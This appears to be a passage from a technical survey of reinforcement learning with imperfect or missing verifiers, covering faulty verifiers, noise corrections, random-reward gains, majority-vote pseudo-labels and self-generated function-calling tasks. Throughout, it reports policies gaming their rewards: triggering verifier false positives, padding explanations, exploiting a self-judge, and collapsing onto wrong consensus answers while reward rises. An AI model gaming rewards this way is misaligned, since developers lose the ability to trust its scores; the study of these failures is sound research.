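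In this experiment, the hack was unusually easy to learn because 30% of the examples used to prepare the model already contained it. It was also easy to correct because every instance came from the same behavior, so auditing some of them was enough to discourage the rest. A verifier with many unrelated flaws would probably need more audits.

Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with an exact one on some training steps. Replacing it on one step in ten was enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required replacing it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

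### Seven faulty verifiers beside an exact one

Error rates measured before training didn't predict the damage in these experiments. Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a measurement that would. Their task uses access rules, which decide whether to allow or block an action such as an agent's tool call. The model is asked to explain a decision by citing the features that determined it, such as the user's role or the tool requested. There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true score is highest when an explanation cites all of the relevant features and nothing else.

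The researchers made seven kinds of faulty verifier. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored the same responses without affecting the training. Beforehand, they measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half. The table shows six of the verifiers. Where a cell has two scores, they are from separate runs. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

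| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact standard | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The exact standard, but with one access rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| The exact standard, but misreading 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
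| Stating the right decision | 0.50 | 0.714 |

With the two verifiers that ignored extra features, the policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. With the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every response earned the full reward almost immediately, and GRPO had no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps.

The verifier with a missing rule did not clearly harm training, even though its scores were often too low. GRPO compares responses within a group, so inaccurate scores can still work as long as they put the responses in roughly the right order. A language-model judge with a selection error of 0.09 also trained the policy about as well as the exact verifier.

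This way of testing a verifier suits graded rewards for function calls. For example, the formula printed in *ToolRL* gives a higher score to a weather request for the wrong city than to one that only omits an optional unit. A developer could find this selection error before training.

But selection error doesn't predict the size of the damage. In ten runs with a second version of the training software, the verifier that rewarded citing enough features always lowered the true score, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. None of the five explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. Their evidence also comes from only one kind of task and small models.

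### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and a developer knows their rates, arithmetic can remove the bias. The average reward is $a$ for a wrong response and $a + J$ for a correct one, so replacing each reward $r$ with

$$\frac{r-a}{J}$$

restores averages of 0 and 1. With $a$ = 0.05 and $b$ = 0.35, an accepted response counts as 1.58 and a rejected one as −0.08. The correction must come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. It also magnifies chance variation as $J$ shrinks. At a $J$ of 0.1, it multiplies every difference by ten.

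*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a correction of this kind and a second one that needs only the false-negative rate, $b$. The second gives accepted responses a weight of $b$ and rejected ones a weight of $-(1-b)$. Correct responses then average 0 and wrong ones average $-J$, so the update pushes only against wrong responses. Developers can estimate $b$ during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers.

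Gupta and Joshi report that this second correction raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming by correcting the verdicts of reward models. Egashira and colleagues are skeptical of such results and describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. If errors are truly random, they only scale the signal, and larger updates can compensate.

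The corrections assume that every question has the same error rates. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, violated this assumption by replacing reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. On such a question, the verifier always rewards the model's usual mistake and never the right answer. Accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points compared with training on clean data. Cai and colleagues' correction didn't help, even with the true error rates. The only remedy that worked was checking the labels again.

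Language models wrote many of the function calls stored as reference answers, including those in the APIGen dataset. If those models made the same mistakes that the policy tends to make, errors in the stored calls will reward the policy for repeating them. The dataset's average error rate would not reveal this.

Researchers have not yet tested either kind of correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

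### Random rewards that raised scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The policy should learn nothing from random rewards, because $J$ is 0 when a coin toss decides each one. The gain from random rewards depended on the model, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

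Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets no further push once its probability reaches 0.12. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the limit, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Clipping can therefore reinforce what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

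*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues, however, that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains. In its account, stronger models are more likely to benefit from a random reward because they produce fewer wrong answers for it to reinforce.

A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and the model filled in the rest correctly for 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On newly generated calculations, Qwen improved steadily only with correct rewards.

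Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baseline used to measure these gains. They argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least beat the same model before this training when its prompt includes a few worked examples, which requires no further training. Some of the reported gain may only make up for a poor prompt.

The most recent evidence suggests that memorization is not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one saved earlier in its original training than the other, on newly generated arithmetic problems. Both learned from the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later version had written the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference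 must come from the models themselves.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with meaningless text but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. One run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The paper suggests that random updates can bring out an ability the model already has if the prompt points toward it.

These results are the best of many runs, so they need some caution. When the later version trained on responses from the earlier one, its best run reached 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A developer with only random rewards couldn't tell which run to keep, because choosing the best one requires an answer key.

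The explanations are still disputed, but all of them mean that a higher score after training doesn't prove that the verifier was right. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing each result with runs that use random rewards or reward only the format. They recommend making these comparisons on more than one family of models, with tests published after the models were trained. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The Countdown results are better supported than most, because ordinary GRPO also greatly improved a Llama model.

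## Rewards with no reference answer at all

Sometimes there is no reference answer, and neither the question nor the environment determines which response is correct. A language model then has to supply the standard. Using the policy itself takes the fewest resources. It can answer a question many times, and its most common answer serves as the label.

### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on the questions of a test without using the answers:

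1. The policy writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the policy using 32 of the responses, and the updated policy casts the next vote.

The table gives accuracy before and after training on three of the tests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
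|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

With rewards based on voting, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much on MATH-500 as it did when trained on the same questions with their real answers. But its MATH-500 score also rose with random rewards, so Llama's 15-point gain is better evidence that voting works.

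Some of the improvement may come from learning when to stop. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, training cut Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average response from 2,339 tokens to 624 and raised the model's accuracy from 25.9% to 71.2%. Before training, the model did worse on these problems than on medium-difficulty ones (36.3%), which suggests that it often failed to present answers it could find. On the hardest problems, its accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

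### Bad labels, accurate rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on the 30 AIME questions, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Even when the label is wrong, a wrong response correctly gets a reward of 0 unless it matches that label.

Rewards are wrong only when the label is wrong, and then only for responses that match the label or give the true answer. Both kinds of response were rare, because the untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of responses on average.

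Suppose that on each question with a wrong label, seven of the 64 responses give the winning answer, one gives the true answer, and 56 give assorted other answers. Eight of the 64 rewards are then wrong, or 12.5%. Questions with wrong labels make up 63% of the total, so the overall error rate is 0.63 × 12.5%, or about 8%.

Zuo and colleagues call this effect a "lucky hit" and describe the rewards as a reliable foundation for training. The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the policy solved only 12.9% of the questions. A verifier that rejected every response would therefore be right about 87% of the time, and GRPO would learn nothing from it. In the example, all seven rewarded responses are wrong. If GRPO trained on all 64 responses, each of the seven would get an advantage of +2.85 and the one correct response would get −0.35, so the policy would learn the wrong answer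 to that question.

The useful signal therefore comes from the questions with right labels. The final AIME score of 40.2% is close to the 37% of labels that were right at the start, as it would be if training had mainly taught the policy to give its majority answer every time. But training can also raise accuracy above that of the initial vote. On AMC, another set of competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote. Each improvement in the policy can also improve the next round of labels.

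### Agreement without correctness

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a study by several of the same researchers, used the voting reward on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-1.7B-Base at first improved as much as it did with reference answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers varied four training settings, but training collapsed even with the most stable combination after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

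This happens because training removes the variation in answers that had kept the rewards accurate. Once every response to a question gives the same answer, they all earn a reward of 1, and the rewards are only as accurate as the policy's answers.

He and colleagues proved that an idealized version of the method converges on its first majority answer. If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would change the probability $p$ of that answer to $p'$, where

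$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the previous policy. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 30%, the true answer at 20%, and $\beta$ is 1. After three rounds, the wrong answer has about 90% and the true answer 3%. The theorem assumes that the majority never changes, and real updates are smaller, but the direction is the same.

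An average score can hide this loss because a policy can offset the problems it loses by becoming more consistent on the rest. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which voting made 21.6% of problems unsolvable for the policy and only 0.7% newly solvable, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

Small training sets are safer. In 600-step runs, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. But a gain from training on a small set doesn't prove that the majority vote was right. When He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong, accuracy still improved on AIME 2024 and another competition test. As with random rewards, the training may have brought out abilities the model already had.

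The researchers also suggest comparing base models by how soon they collapse under this training. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. Across seven models, a later collapse predicted a larger gain from ordinary RLVR. They say the measure needs no labels, but their definition compares each reward with the one the real answer would have given, so a developer without answers would see only the reward rising.

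Newer methods count the votes differently. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards everything except the winning answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how limited sampling makes the vote less reliable on some prompts than on others. Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods with no outside signal can delay a collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

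### Voting on function calls

Votes on function calls face another difficulty, because correct calls can differ in form. Suppose the policy writes eight calls for the earlier request to book two seats to Oslo, and the tool accepts a city name or an airport code:

| `destination` | `passengers` | Number of responses | Right booking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Oslo` | 1 | 3 | no |
| `Oslo` | 2 | 2 | yes |
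| `OSL` | 2 | 2 | yes |
| `Oslo, Norway` | 2 | 1 | yes |

Five of the eight calls are right, but a wrong call wins the vote, so GRPO gives each wrong call an advantage of +1.29 and each right call an advantage of −0.77.

Merging equivalent calls before the vote would fix this, but it requires the same rules for names, defaults and formats that function-call checkers often get wrong. Voting on each parameter separately would also work, since two passengers beats one by five votes to three, but it can fail when parameters depend on each other. Suppose seven calls order a shelf one meter long. Three write 100 and `cm`, two write 1 and `m`, and two write 1 and `meter`. The value 1 and the unit `cm` win their separate votes, so the combined call orders a shelf one centimeter long, which none of the seven calls did.

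A program could instead run the calls and take a majority vote over the results. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a similar method for building tools. It runs several candidate tools on the same unlabeled cases and counts their outputs as votes, along with the conclusions of agents that investigated the cases. Candidates whose outputs differ from the majority go through another round of revision. For function calls, voting would suit searches better than bookings, because each booking returns a different confirmation number. Failed searches could also win the vote, since many different mistakes return the same "No results found".

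*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, IBM Research, 2025) used a majority vote among 32 calls as a baseline for choosing which call to submit. Neither study used the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether doing so would cause the same collapse in function calling as in mathematics.

### Tasks and answers from the same model

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, February 2026), by some of the researchers behind *ToolRL*, uses no dataset. Training starts with two copies of one model. The *generator* invents a user's request, a list of tools and a reference call. The *solver* learns to produce that call from the request and the tools.

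The generator trains first, with GRPO and a reward of up to six points:

| Part | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 3 | the required sections are present, and the tools and the call parse |
| Validity | 1 | the tool is on the list (0.4), required parameters are present (0.4), and the values appear in the request (0.2) |
| Difficulty | 1 | the solver reproduces the reference call in two to six of eight attempts |
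| Coherence | 1 | the solver gives the task a high rating for how well the call fits the request |

Outside the target range, the difficulty score falls gradually, to 0.58 for one or seven matches and 0.11 for eight. A task with zero matches scores 0 because it may be impossible.

The trained generator then writes 10,000 tasks. A program removes near-duplicates and discards tasks on which the solver too rarely agrees with the reference call. It selects 2,000 tasks of mixed difficulty from the rest, and the solver trains on them, starting with the easiest. The whole cycle runs three times.

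The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, calculated from the separate scores.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.9 | 42.5 |

(The paper gives the second model's final average as 47.84, but its five scores average 47.29.)

Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that self-made tasks can beat human supervision. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.1% after supervised fine-tuning on *ToolRL*'s 4,000 examples and 43.6% after fine-tuning on xLAM. Training on self-made tasks gave a higher average than *ToolRL*'s data only because of one benchmark, SealTools, where the model scored 83.0%, compared with 72.8% for the one trained on *ToolRL*'s data. On the other four benchmarks, the model trained on *ToolRL*'s data was a point ahead on average. The comparison also changes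 both the training method and the data, and language models, not human experts, wrote the calls in xLAM.

Most of the gain didn't require a trained generator. When the researchers left the generator untrained, the solver still reached 41.65%.

### What the agreement filter misses

Suppose the generator writes a request to book a table for "4 adults and 2 children", with a reference call that sets `party_size` to 4. The tool exists, the parameter is present, and the number 4 appears in the request. The correct value, 6, does not, so a correct reference would lose the points for matching values. If the solver makes the same mistake in half of its attempts, the faulty task gets the full difficulty score and may pass the agreement filter. If it passes, the solver is rewarded for counting only the adults.

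Agreement is weak evidence when the generator and solver began as the same model, because they are likely to share its misunderstandings. Requiring agreement can also exclude good tasks. If the reference is right but the solver never finds it, the generator gets no difficulty points, and the filter can't distinguish the task from an impossible one.

The calls can't be run because the invented tools exist only as descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that small models sometimes write poor tasks that pass every check. They consider these cases infrequent, but also call the lack of reliable measures of label quality a key obstacle.

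The solver's remaining mistakes are the kind this filter is least able to catch. Training nearly halved structural errors, such as choosing the wrong tool or making the wrong number of calls. Wrong values and missing arguments also became less common, but they remained the main problem.

### Judges that score a call

A learned judge can score a call without a reference for that request, although someone has to supply right and wrong examples to train it. Agarwal and colleagues had 11 language models answer requests from public datasets, including APIGen, and kept calls that differed from the stored ones. This gave them 180,000 pairs of a stored call and a supposedly wrong one. They trained ToolRM, a family of reward models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to give the stored call the higher score. If two calls score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the model's estimate of the probability that the first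 is better is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

so a lead of 2 points means about 88%.

To test such judges, the researchers built FC-RewardBench from BFCL's single requests. It has 1,500 pairs of calls, each with one correct and one wrong call, and the judge must prefer the correct one. In 650 pairs, the wrong call has an incorrect parameter value, and in 403 it uses the wrong function. Six general language models with 70 to 685 billion parameters all scored above 80% as judges, where guessing would score 50%. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of ToolRM beat all six.

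An accuracy of 80% on pairs means a selection error of 0.20. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, a verifier with about the same error made the policy worse. That result may not carry over to function calls, but it suggests that 80% is a low standard for a training reward.

The test pairs may also be easier than the choices that arise in training. A model with half a billion parameters wrote 687 of the 1,500 wrong calls, and a stronger policy's mistakes are likely to be subtler. Some of the "wrong" calls may be right, since any mismatch with the stored answer counts as an error in both the benchmark and the training data. In the weather example, ToolRM could learn to penalize a call that omits the optional `units`.

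Agarwal and colleagues used ToolRM to choose among finished calls and to select training data, but not as a reward for reinforcement learning:

- With the 14-billion-parameter judge choosing the best of 32 calls, Qwen3-0.6B's average on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 64.4%. Qwen3-32B scored 63.8% with a single call.
- Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the 8,000 examples that ToolRM rated highest gave an average of 62.5%, compared with 61.0% for all 16,000 and 58.4% for a random 8,000.

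When ToolRM chose among 32 calls for each of BFCL's single requests, Qwen3-1.7B's total errors fell from 742 to 573, but errors on requests that no tool fitted rose from 185 to 210. ToolRM seems to score making a call higher than making none, even when no call is appropriate. A policy trained on its scores could learn to call a tool for every request.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards a response according to the probability a separate model assigns to its text. The policy can't raise this reward just by agreeing with itself, but predictable text can still be wrong. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge that labels each tool call useful, neutral or harmful without a reference solution. The judge reads the tool's output and the policy's subsequent reasoning,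 so the policy writes part of the evidence, although the prompt tells the judge to ignore any instructions in that text.

A model can also judge its own work. He et al. tried this on Countdown, where they could compare the model's verdicts with an exact check. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge, and then recovered to more than half. True accuracy kept improving. An instruction-tuned version of the model rose from above 60% to above 80%. Training worked with either of two judging prompts for that version, but with only one for the base model. Countdown is a favorable case, because checking a sum is much easier than finding it. Deciding whether a function call matches an ambiguous request may be as hard as writing the call.

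### A little outside checking

A few independent checks can prevent much of the damage from voting. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policy votes on an answer, and a program then tries to prove it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with real answers. Two other models gave similar results.

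Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original question. Translation can introduce mistakes, and only 84.5% of the answers this system accepted were correct. The system also works only on questions that a program can translate into formal mathematics, which rules out most requests for function calls.

An unreliable check can help if it influences the vote without deciding it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs code to test the policy's answers and gives those that pass more weight in the vote. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were correct, yet the weighted vote beat the unweighted vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

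Suppose the true answer has six votes and the most popular wrong answer has eight. Ten responses pass the check: three with the true answer, two with the popular wrong one, and five with assorted others. Only 30% of the passing responses are correct. But if each passing response counts as five votes and every other response as one, the true answer wins by 18 to 16, because the other errors are spread over many answers. Discarding every response that failed the check made training worse. One likely reason is that this removes the true answer entirely whenever every response containing it fails the check.

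People can also supply some of the labels. In another study in the survey, real answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. Random labels often go to problems where the majority answer is already correct. One study found the majority answer wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems, so roughly three in four random labels there would confirm the majority answer.
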